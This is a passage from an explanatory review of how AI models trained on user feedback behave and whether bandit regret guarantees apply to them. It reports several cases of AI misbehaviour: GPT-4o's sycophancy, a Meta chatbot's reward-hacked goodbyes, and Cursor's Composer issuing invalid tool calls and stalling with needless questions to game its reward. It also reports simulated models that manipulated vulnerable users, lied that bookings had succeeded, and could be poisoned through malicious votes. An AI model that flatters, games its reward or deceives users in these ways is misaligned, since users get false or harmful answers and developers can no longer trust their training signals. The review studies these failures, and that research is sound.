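The strength of the guarantee depends on the hypotheses. Suppose Alice and Bob each earn 1 if they choose the same one of two doors, and 0 otherwise. If Alice's hypothesis allows Bob to do anything, the most she can guarantee is 1/2, by choosing at random, although they could each earn 1 by cooperating. If she also considers the hypothesis that Bob picks the left door at least 90% of the time, and it is true, her benchmark rises to 0.9. A hypothesis that allows every arm to give zero reward sets the benchmark at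 zero, which every learner meets.

The theory still requires one hypothesis to be true, though that hypothesis can be incomplete. Appel and Kosoy consider this much more realistic than requiring a complete description. In their example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the objects fairly well, and a credal set covers what people might do. But if the safe arm in the earlier example fell to 0.3, no true hypothesis would imply a minimum of 0.5, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Designers can reduce this risk by widening the credal sets, but that also lowers the benchmark.

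The robust bandit also assumes that the reward is a known function of what the learner observes. It can allow for unpredictable users. But if users consistently overrate flattery and the learner treats their ratings as its reward, the guarantee applies to the ratings, not to the true value of the answers.

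## What has happened when language models were trained on their users' feedback?

Companies that trained language models on their users' feedback usually got better feedback afterward, but most also reported that the model had picked up an unwanted habit. Some of these habits were easy to spot, such as repeatedly saying goodbye, but one got past the company's tests and reached the public. Experiments with simulated users have tested conditions that a company couldn't test with real ones. Some let models learn for up to a year, and some included users who were vulnerable, malicious or just polite.

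### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

The April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included newer data and changed how the model used memory.

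Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but doesn't name them as the only cause. In some cases, memory also made the sycophancy worse.

An invented example shows how changes that seem safe when tested separately can cause a failure when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores an accurate answer 0.1 above a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.1 higher. If one new signal gets 30% of the weight and the primary signal keeps 70%, the accurate answer still scores 0.04 higher overall. If both new signals get 30%, the primary signal keeps only 40%, and the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher. OpenAI didn't publish its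 weights, so outsiders can't work out how much the ratings contributed.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the model, a decision it now calls wrong.

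The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which were partly the same kind of evidence as the training used. If users overrate flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. The expert testers offered a separate check, but OpenAI gave it too little weight.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

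OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users tire of flattery, but not if they keep enjoying it. OpenAI later addressed the problem more directly by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good.

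### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta ran a similar experiment on purpose and published more of the numbers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the "love" (heart) reactions that people leave on messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose this reaction partly because new users who left more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week, though this is a correlation.

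Hearts are so rare that a chatbot can't learn much from them directly, so Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million logged examples to predict whether a reply would get one. They raised the share of those examples with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough to learn from. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use.

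They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same but varying the weight on predicted hearts. This was a single round of training on old logs. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in live heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
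|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In a million prompts, a 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many of them.

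The goodbyes were a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when a user's message was unclear. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the middle version, but its rate of "bye" nearly tripled, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

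The extra goodbyes can't explain much of the increase in hearts. They appeared in about 2% more replies, so even if each doubled the chance of a heart, they would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed when they read the replies. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

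The helpfulness score fell by 16% and safety scores fell in both trained versions, although the paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as "maintaining helpfulness and safety". One reason safety fell is that users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so a designer who relied on it alone would be training mainly for tone. Han and colleagues recommend using it only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

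### Code edits that users keep

Programmers give more informative feedback than chatbot users, because bad code tends to cause them trouble. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained two models on what its users do. The first is Tab, the suggestion system that Behdin and colleagues cited as evidence for learning after release. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

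0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Tab should therefore make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than before, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming they used the editor about as much. The improvement was that Tab interrupted them less often with unwanted suggestions.

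The second model, Composer, carries out whole programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a loop that can produce a new version every five hours or so:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights.
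3. It runs the new version through a set of coding tests to check for serious regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

Fast releases help because the training method works best on data from the version it is updating, but they also leave less time to notice a mistake. OpenAI took about two days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery, and at full speed Cursor would release nine or ten versions in that time.

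In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster. These are the company's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error. Like Tab's acceptance rate, these measures probably overlap with what the training rewards.

Jackson and colleagues found two ways in which Composer had exploited its reward. To read files or run commands, the model has to issue tool calls in a set format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. If Composer had a 20% chance of completing a hard task, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, an attempt with valid calls would score −0.6 on average, while one with an invalid call would be discarded without a penalty. Training made valid attempts at such tasks less likely but did not discourage invalid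 calls, so Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that Composer was editing much less often, and changed the reward. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but Cursor intended that because Tab's users hadn't asked for a suggestion, while Composer's users had asked for code.

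Cursor argues that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and react when something goes wrong, so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. This is a fair argument for faults that users notice or that show up in a monitored statistic. But if a programmer keeps an edit that contains a security hole, the training loop will probably count the edit as a success.

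### Vulnerable users and malicious ones

Researchers had warned about this kind of training before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in rounds, each time using simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations. The model behaved almost entirely safely at first, but within a few rounds it had learned harmful ways to earn approval.

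In one test, the model acted as a therapist, and some simulated users gave higher ratings when it encouraged something harmful that they wanted to do. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because the harmful behaviour appeared only with these users.

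In another test, the model tried to book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy test, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

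The main weakness of this work is that language models simulated the users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them exploitable. Real people may reward manipulation less often, or in ways that are harder for a model to predict. The later GPT-4o case supports the general concern because real users responded well to a flattering model, but OpenAI hasn't reported that the model targeted vulnerable people.

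Some users may also mislead a model deliberately. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers can change a shared model's behaviour for everyone, including what it states as fact. The effect depended mainly on the number of malicious votes and much less on their share of the total, so even large amounts of honest feedback gave limited protection. The altered models scored about the same as before on a general knowledge test, so such a test wouldn't have revealed the change.

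This is a weakness in the training method, but the experiments don't show how vulnerable commercial products are to it. Hillel and colleagues simulated the feedback and used open models with about seven billion parameters. The effects were mostly weaker when the model wrote its own answer than when it chose between two. Companies may also filter votes in ways the experiments left out.

### Small models that train every night

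Most of these cases cover a few rounds of training. Kongsilp (2026) studied much longer loops in *Learning through Discernment*, running 127 simulated "lives". Most lasted two weeks, and some lasted up to a year. In each life, a language model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Each night, the model trained on those attempts, called lessons, and on other recent lessons. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop.

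Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. On 50 test requests, the untrained model scored about 13 out of 100. The first experiment compared four judges and a model that never trained, with five lives for each.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Mean score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | the shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
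| Stated verdict | the user's type of reaction, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | its own review of the attempt | 27 |
| The model, with the user's words | its own review plus what the user said | 23 |
| None | no training | 14 |

Models that judged themselves learned quickly at first. Those that did so without the user's words averaged 55 after a week, close to the 62 of models that learned from the true outcome, but their score fell by about half in the second week. Kongsilp then ran five models that judged themselves with the user's words for a year. They never recovered and ended with an average of 5, while a model that learned from the true outcome still scored 61. Changing how the model stored what it had learned didn't prevent the decline.

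The model mostly learned to complete a purchase, which is a fairly simple skill. Before training, it usually ran out of steps without buying anything, and it completed a purchase on 19% of test requests. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something 99% of the time, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. In runs that collapsed, it had almost stopped buying.

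### When politeness looks like success

Kongsilp next used a separate small model, the reader, as the judge. The reader receives the user's request and reaction but not the work itself, and it never changes during a life, so the learner can't influence how it judges. With simulated users who reacted plainly, five lives with the first version of the reader averaged 40 on day 14, compared with 16 for self-judging models, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

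In the next experiment, the simulated users behaved more like people. Some complained or said nothing, and others thanked the assistant for trying and gave up. A second version of the reader often mistook this politeness for approval. When a shopper asked for loafers under $60 and the assistant bought nothing, the shopper thanked it warmly and left, and the reader gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five lives fell to a score between 0 and 3 after the first night. Each had learned that night from one to three failures that the reader had scored as successes.

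A few bad lessons could do this much damage because the model had hardly any others to train on. Lives with a reader had at most six accepted lessons on the first night, so a single failure could make up most of the training. After that, the model rarely bought anything, so it had almost no successes to help it recover. The greedy learner that never tries the better style of answer is stuck for a similar reason.

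The third version of the reader first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict, and scores the reaction only if so. On recorded reactions, it counted 1.0% of the cases where users complained politely or gave up as successes, down from 15.8%, but it also missed more real approval. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of models that learned from true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from one failure for which the user had said thanks.

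The scores of the four good lives then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. At least 90% of their lessons were still real successes, but they had only about two a day, compared with about 20 for models that learned from true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline. Training a model on true outcomes with only two lessons a day would help answer this, but he didn't run that test.

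A more capable reader might not solve the politeness problem either. The reader learned from a 32-billion-parameter model that had written some of the practice reactions, yet classed about half of its politely unhappy reactions and about half of its sarcastic ones as approval.

Across 97 two-week lives in the shop, the share of failures among a model's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score, where −1 would mean that a life with a larger share of failures always finished lower. Kongsilp points out that this figure is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The correlation also partly reflects differences between judges, and it falls to −0.61 without the lives that learned from true outcomes.

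The first night gives better evidence because all the models start at about the same level. In seven of the 20 lives with a reader, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and in that one the model had never accepted any lessons.

### When users can't see the outcome

In the shop, users always knew whether they had received what they wanted. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. The models trained on airline and retail tasks for 30 days. Telecom tasks, which were not used in training, tested whether the training affected other skills. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed before and after training, averaged over three lives.

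| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Lessons that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 100% |
| 1.7B, reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 20% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 100% |
| 0.6B, reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 20% |

When the reader was the judge, 80% of the lessons were failures that the customer had thanked the model for. The reader was right that the customers were sincerely grateful, but they didn't know that the model had used the wrong payment method or failed to cancel a flight. As with users who overrate flattery, interpreting their reactions more accurately could not have corrected the error.

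Customers' thanks gave the model almost no information about whether it had succeeded. Of the conversations in which the reader detected approval, 20% were successes. Picking conversations at random would have given nearly the same share, since the larger models that learned from true outcomes completed about 18% of their practice conversations. On airline tasks, thanks could even be misleading. Before any training, the reader detected approval after 30% of failed tasks but only 6% of successful ones, probably because the right response to some airline requests is to refuse them, and customers rarely thank someone for a refusal.

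Training on true outcomes didn't produce a better model overall. The larger model's completion rate across all test tasks fell from 23% to 13%, and to 4% when it learned from the reader. About three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often, and performance fell on telecom tasks, which they never practised. With three lives for each judge, the difference between 13% and 4% isn't statistically significant, though the difference on airline tasks is large. There was no untrained comparison group.

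These results call for some caution, since all the users were simulated and Kongsilp, the sole author, designed the ones in the shop himself. The instructions for labelling the third reader's training data included an example almost identical to the reaction that the second had misread, so that kind of user isn't an independent test of the third reader's improvement. The models that learned from true outcomes, unlike the rest, never retried a failed task, which could explain part of their advantage. Much larger models may judge their own work better and be less easily ruined by one bad lesson. But they would still have a problem when users can't see the outcome, because the information is missing from the feedback.

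### What users know and models don't

The same argument also supports user feedback, because users sometimes know things the model doesn't. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much this helps. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had pointed out a problem. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, each revised the original answer with and without the user's comment.

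According to an automated check, reading the user's comment raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are rough, because human reviewers agreed only weakly with the check on real conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The check also assessed whether the revision had dealt with the user's comment, which favors a model that has read it.

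Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner test, in which Gemini 3 Flash inserted a known error into a good answer, for example by reversing a condition in code, and also wrote the simulated user's feedback. Human reviewers agreed well with the check on these answers (kappa = 0.81). Feedback that explained how to fix the error raised Gemini's success rate from 86% to 96%.

Less specific feedback helped less. In a smaller sample, telling the model only that something was wrong, much as a thumbs-down does, added 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. Naming the problem added 6 and 17, and explaining the solution added 9 and 32. A company that keeps only the ratings therefore discards much of what its users could teach the model. Even the small gain from "this is wrong" is probably an overestimate, because the complaints in the experiment were nearly always justified.

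Earlier researchers had concluded that such feedback was too noisy to be much use, partly because automated judges preferred revisions made without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judges were at fault. They examined real conversations in which, by their check, only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model used as the judge, preferred that revision in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. It seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections of substance.

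The judge also tended to make more mistakes where its help was most needed. When Gemini 3 Flash compared Qwen's revisions, it identified the correct one 88% of the time for errors it could fix without help, but only 72% of the time for errors on which it had needed feedback itself. Developers who use one language model to decide which user corrections to keep may therefore discard some of the most valuable ones.

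The models revised each answer using the user's comment, without any training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect that a model trained on such comments would make fewer of the same mistakes with other users, but they haven't shown this. Before the revisions, they removed comments that reflected one person's taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. Only about 48% of the comments remained, so a system that learned from all of them would often apply one user's preferences to everyone else.

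## Do the regret guarantees carry over to large learned models?

Most of the regret guarantees don't carry over to a large model that learns from its users. They depend on five assumptions: the learner has an exact posterior, its model contains or nearly contains the truth, the corruption level C is small, exploring does no harm beyond the reward lost in that round, and the environment doesn't react to the learner. A large model doesn't reliably meet any of them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these failures than for others, and in a few cases a learned model has come close enough to meeting an assumption for the method to work.

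### Putting numbers in the bounds

A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, commonly 4,096 of them in medium-sized models. Reward models often end in a weighted sum of such numbers, so the theorems for linear bandits are the natural ones to try. Suppose the best weights predict the true reward of every answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within ε = 0.01, which would be excellent for a reward model. Suppose also that the system has 1,000,000 interactions and the feedback is wrong by a full point in 5% of them, so C is 50,000.

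| Source of loss | Order of the bound | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, optimistic algorithm | d√T | 4.1 |
| Learning, posterior sampling | d√(dT) | 262 |
| Model error | εT√d | 0.64 |
| False rewards, adversary sees each action | dC | 205 |
| False rewards, adversary commits first | √d·C | 3.2 |

No learner can lose more than 1 per round, so four of the five bounds rule nothing out. The dC term, for example, is about 205 million, but the system can lose at most one million. The model-error term rules out very little. If the best answer is worth 0.7, a loss bound of 0.64 guarantees a reward of only 0.06.

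More data would reduce only the learning terms per round. The optimistic bound falls below the largest possible loss after d², or about 17 million, rounds and reaches 0.1 per round after 1.7 billion, which would take about four days at Cursor Tab's 400 million requests a day. But the terms for model error and false rewards grow in proportion to T, so they would not shrink per round even after a year. For dC to fall to 0.1 per round, no more than 24 of the million ratings could be completely false.

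### A vacuous bound doesn't predict failure

These bounds allow for the worst possible arrangement of errors, but real errors may add up to much less. The factor of √d comes from small errors that all push the total in the same direction. If each of the 4,096 errors is equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the typical total for an answer with equal values on every feature is 0.01 instead of 0.64.

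The same is true of false ratings. Suppose 5% of ratings are reversed at random, so that a thumbs-up is recorded as silence or silence as a thumbs-up. The apparent success rate of concise answers falls from 60% to 59%, and that of detailed answers from 70% to 68%. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.09, so the two-style assistant needs perhaps a quarter more trials to find the better style. But C is still around 50,000, half of what the assistant would lose by always writing concise answers, so even the best corruption guarantee is weak in a case where the learner would do well.

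A learner repeats whatever gets a high score, and some answers get high scores because of errors, so the errors it encounters aren't a random sample. Experiments are needed to determine whether a large model's errors behave more like the random case or the worst case.

### Posteriors that are slightly wrong

Nobody can compute an exact posterior over billions of weights, so a large model that uses posterior sampling has to draw from an approximation. *Thompson Sampling and Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) proved that even a small constant error in the posterior can make regret linear, by causing too little exploration or too much.

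Suppose the assistant knows how well concise answers do, and its true posterior gives a 1% chance that detailed answers are better. An approximation that rounds this chance down to zero differs from the posterior by a KL divergence of only 0.01. But an assistant using this approximation never writes a detailed answer, so it never gets any evidence that would correct the approximation. If its prior is correct, detailed answers are better in 1% of such cases, and in those cases it loses the difference in reward between the two styles in every round.

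Now suppose the evidence leaves no doubt that detailed answers are worse, but the approximation still gives them a 1% chance of being better. The assistant will keep writing them in one round out of a hundred on average, so its expected loss per round never shrinks. According to Phan and colleagues, a little forced exploration can fix the neglect of an action, even when the approximation error is large. But more exploration doesn't help here, because the assistant is already trying actions that the evidence has ruled out.

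In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) tested neural posteriors at different temperatures in deep Q-learning, where a network learns to predict the total future reward of each action. At a temperature of 1, the agent samples from the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Below 1, it acts as if it were more certain, and at 0 it keeps only the weights that fit best.

If the prior and the assumed noise were right, a temperature of 1 should work best. But on four simplified Atari games, with 50 runs each, the agent did better at lower temperatures, even on the game for which van der Vaart and colleagues had tuned it at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0 also had an advantage on Deep Sea, a task that tests exploration, where false certainty should do the most harm.

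They then looked for the cause. Such agents usually start from a Gaussian prior over their weights, but the weights of trained networks included far more extreme values than a Gaussian would predict. A Laplace prior, which has heavier tails, fitted better and improved performance with almost no extra computation. A prior fitted to the trained weights from other games improved performance further and nearly closed the gap between temperatures 1 and 0 in three of the four games.

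The assumed noise was wrong too, since statistical tests rejected a normal distribution for the agents' prediction errors in all 19 environments. But when van der Vaart and colleagues gave agents the error distribution measured in each game, the agents did much worse than those with only an improved prior, and in one game they learned nothing. The assumed noise also determines the training signal, and the measured distribution's sharp peak probably made training unstable.

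These networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, so the results are only indirect evidence about large models. The agents also drew from an approximate posterior at every temperature, which makes it hard to separate the effects of a bad prior from those of a bad approximation. Still, if designers can't specify a sound prior for a network this small, they are unlikely to be able to specify one for a network with billions of weights.

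### Sampling missing outcomes

A sequence model may not need an explicit prior at all. Cai and colleagues, whose earlier example showed how lasting the harm from a pessimistic prior can be, found a way to do posterior sampling with a model that only predicts the next outcome. They imagine a table with the reward that each action would bring in each round. Anyone who could see the whole table would know the best action, so the learner's uncertainty is entirely about the missing entries. In each round:

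1. The learner enters the rewards it has observed.
2. For each action, the sequence model draws the missing rewards one at a time, based on the action's description, its observed rewards and the rewards drawn so far.
3. The learner plays the action with the highest average in the completed table.
4. It discards the drawn rewards and records the real one.

If the model's predictions are correct, this procedure plays each action with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best.

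Each reward must be drawn conditional on the earlier draws. Suppose one coin is fair and another always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. The predicted chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, so a single prediction can't distinguish them. But a long series of draws for the fair coin will average about 50% heads, while a series for the other coin will be all heads or all tails. The spread of these averages across many series shows how much the learner could still find out.

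Cai and colleagues tested two shortcuts that ignore this. Drawing a single reward for each action and playing the action with the highest draw led to linear regret, because ordinary noise in the rewards kept the learner exploring indefinitely. Averaging many separate draws of the next reward removed the noise but also the variation that drives exploration, so the learner became greedy.

A large model's predictions are never exactly correct. For K actions, Cai and colleagues prove that average regret per round is at most

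√(K log K / 2T) + √(K·L/2),

where L is the model's excess prediction loss. This is the extra loss, compared with a perfect predictor, that the model incurs in predicting one action's whole sequence of T outcomes. The loss for each outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The proof treats the model as a simulator. In the simulated world, the learner's beliefs are correct, so the ordinary bound holds there, and the second term limits how far the simulated and real worlds can differ.

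This result reduces a deployment problem to prediction, which developers already work on. The bound has no extra factor to account for the learner's choices determining its data. But L, the excess loss, has to be tiny. With 10 actions and 1,000 rounds, the first term is 0.11, and for the second to be 0.1, L has to total 0.002 over all 1,000 outcomes. If L is 0.2, the bound is vacuous. Developers also can't measure L directly, because they don't know how well a perfect predictor would do. They can only tell which of two models predicts better.

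Good prior information can lower the regret bound when there are many actions. If an action's description gives it less than a 1/T chance of being the best, where T is the number of rounds, an exact learner rarely tries it. For example, if a site has 1,000 articles and 10,000 rounds, and the headlines leave only 20 articles plausible, the bound falls from 0.59 to 0.18 per round. But if the model has wrongly ruled out the best article, the learner is unlikely to collect the data that would correct the mistake.

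Cai and colleagues trained a neural network that had nearly the same regret as exact posterior sampling on synthetic data, where the correct posterior was known. They then simulated recommendations of about 11,000 real news articles, using a small language model to predict clicks from headlines. Their method had the lowest regret of those tested, though its advantage over ordinary posterior sampling with a uniform prior, which ignores the headlines, was modest. It also gave accurate ranges for the click rates of articles it hadn't seen in training, while the ranges from an ensemble of 50 networks, a standard way to measure uncertainty, were badly overconfident.

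*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to choices that depend on the user. The model fills in the missing outcomes, and the learner fits a decision rule to the completed data and applies it to the current user. With an exact generative model, two actions and a linear rule based on 4,096 features, the regret bound after a million rounds is about 0.24 per round, ignoring constants. This is far lower than the 4.1 in the earlier table because the bound is an average over likely problems, not a guarantee for the worst one. It holds even if no rule of the chosen type is optimal, because regret is measured against the best rule of that type.

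These are the closest links so far between regret theory and language models, but both methods replace the assumption about the posterior with an assumption that the training data come from earlier tasks that resemble the new one. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real logs may be limited and skewed by whatever system chose the earlier actions.

### Hypotheses written in words

Users' comments often explain what is wrong with an answer, which a single score can't do. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that reads such comments and never sees a reward. Its hypotheses are texts, such as descriptions of what a user likes, and each one determines the reward of every action. The learner uses a verifier to score how badly each hypothesis conflicts with the feedback.

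Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps the hypotheses that fit the feedback so far. If one action is the best under all of them, it plays that action. Otherwise it is optimistic and plays the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis. Regret is of order

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √D,

where N is roughly the number of distinct hypotheses and D measures how many different actions the learner may have to try before the feedback settles their rewards. If the verifier's score has a suitable form, such as a squared error, T^(3/4) improves to √T.

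More informative feedback makes D much smaller. Suppose the task is to find a hidden five-step solution, with ten candidates for each step.

| Feedback | Order of D | Bound per round over a million rounds, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | 100,000 | 18 |
| Which step is the first mistake | 50 | 0.41 |
| How to correct the first mistake | 5 | 0.13 |

The bound of 18 is also vacuous, even though the problem is manageable. A learner could try all 100,000 solutions and lose at most 0.1 per round by doing so.

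The theorem doesn't need numerical rewards, but it requires the truth to be among the hypotheses. It also requires unbiased feedback, meaning that feedback from the true environment must, on average, conflict least with the true hypothesis. Xu and colleagues can allow for small errors, but not for a user who praises every flattering answer, because that user's comments would fit the hypothesis that flattery is good better than they fit the truth.

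### Do language models explore?

The randomness in posterior sampling decreases as evidence arrives, but a language model's randomness comes from settings that need not depend on what it still has to learn, so variation in its answers doesn't mean that it is exploring.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 simple bandit problems, with the history of choices and rewards in the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it both reasoned step by step and received a summary of each arm's results. Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that language models did worse than a simple linear regression at using past rewards to pick the best action, but were more useful for suggesting promising candidates when there were too many possible actions to try them all.

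Xu and colleagues tested a practical version of HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on text versions of Battleship and Minesweeper. The model writes several hypotheses that fit the feedback, proposes an action for each, and then scores every action under every hypothesis. HELiX consistently earned more reward than the same model acting on a single chain of reasoning. The difference was especially large in Minesweeper, where a player has to gather information.

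HELiX uses more computation than a single chain of reasoning. This might explain part of its advantage but is unlikely to explain all of it, because a version that was always optimistic, and never checked whether one action was the best under all hypotheses, did worse than the full method. Xu and colleagues caution that a language model may not produce a varied enough set of hypotheses or score them fairly, and without those abilities the practical version has no guarantee.

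All these tests used models that newer ones have surpassed, so the results provide little evidence about how well current models explore on their own. They do show that an algorithm around the model can supply exploration the model lacks.

Even a model that can explore well may have to limit its trials, because they can be harmful or expensive. In the theorems, the only harm from a bad trial is the reward lost relative to the best action, but a bad trial by a medical AI assistant can injure someone. In one project that trains a language model to propose better ways of training other models, testing one proposal for a fairly small model takes about 45 hours on a modern AI chip. Testing the 25,600 proposals needed for ordinary reinforcement learning would cost over $16 million.

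### When the learner moves away from its reward predictor

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on rewards predicted by a second language model, to avoid running a real experiment for each proposal. The second model read the records of 100 real experiments and predicted how much each new proposal would help.

They compared a predictor whose records never changed with one whose records were periodically updated with the results of real experiments on some of the proposals it rated highest. They evaluated both predictors by running real experiments on groups of four proposals. Sign agreement is the share of proposals for which the prediction and the experimental result matched on whether the proposal was above or below its group's average.

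| Training step | Fixed records: sign agreement | Fixed records: rewarded proposals that were really below average | Updated records: sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 | 18% | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 46% | 0.65 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 55% | 0.62 |

By step 128, the fixed predictor did worse than a coin toss, and most of the proposals it rewarded were below average. At step 16, both predictors still had the same records, so the difference between 0.78 and 0.68 roughly shows how much these figures vary by chance. The later fall is much larger.

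One change to a small model called NanoChat shows how this happened. The initial records contained no example of the change, and the predictor scored it at around +1 when its real value was about −1.5. Under the fixed predictor, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the other run, Lin and colleagues tested seven proposals that included the change, and five made the model worse. The predictor then lowered its score for the change, and the share fell to 8%.

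They also had the predictor judge the same proposals from step 96 with each set of records. It ordered 46% of pairs correctly with the initial records and 61% with the updated ones. The updates therefore improved its accuracy directly, and not only by leading the trained model towards proposals that were easier to judge.

The corruption theorems treat C as a budget that the learner does not control. Here the learner increased the corruption by moving towards proposals that the predictor overrated. The share of wrong rewards tripled from 18%. Even a constant share would have made C grow in proportion to training time, which is enough to make the bounds vacuous.

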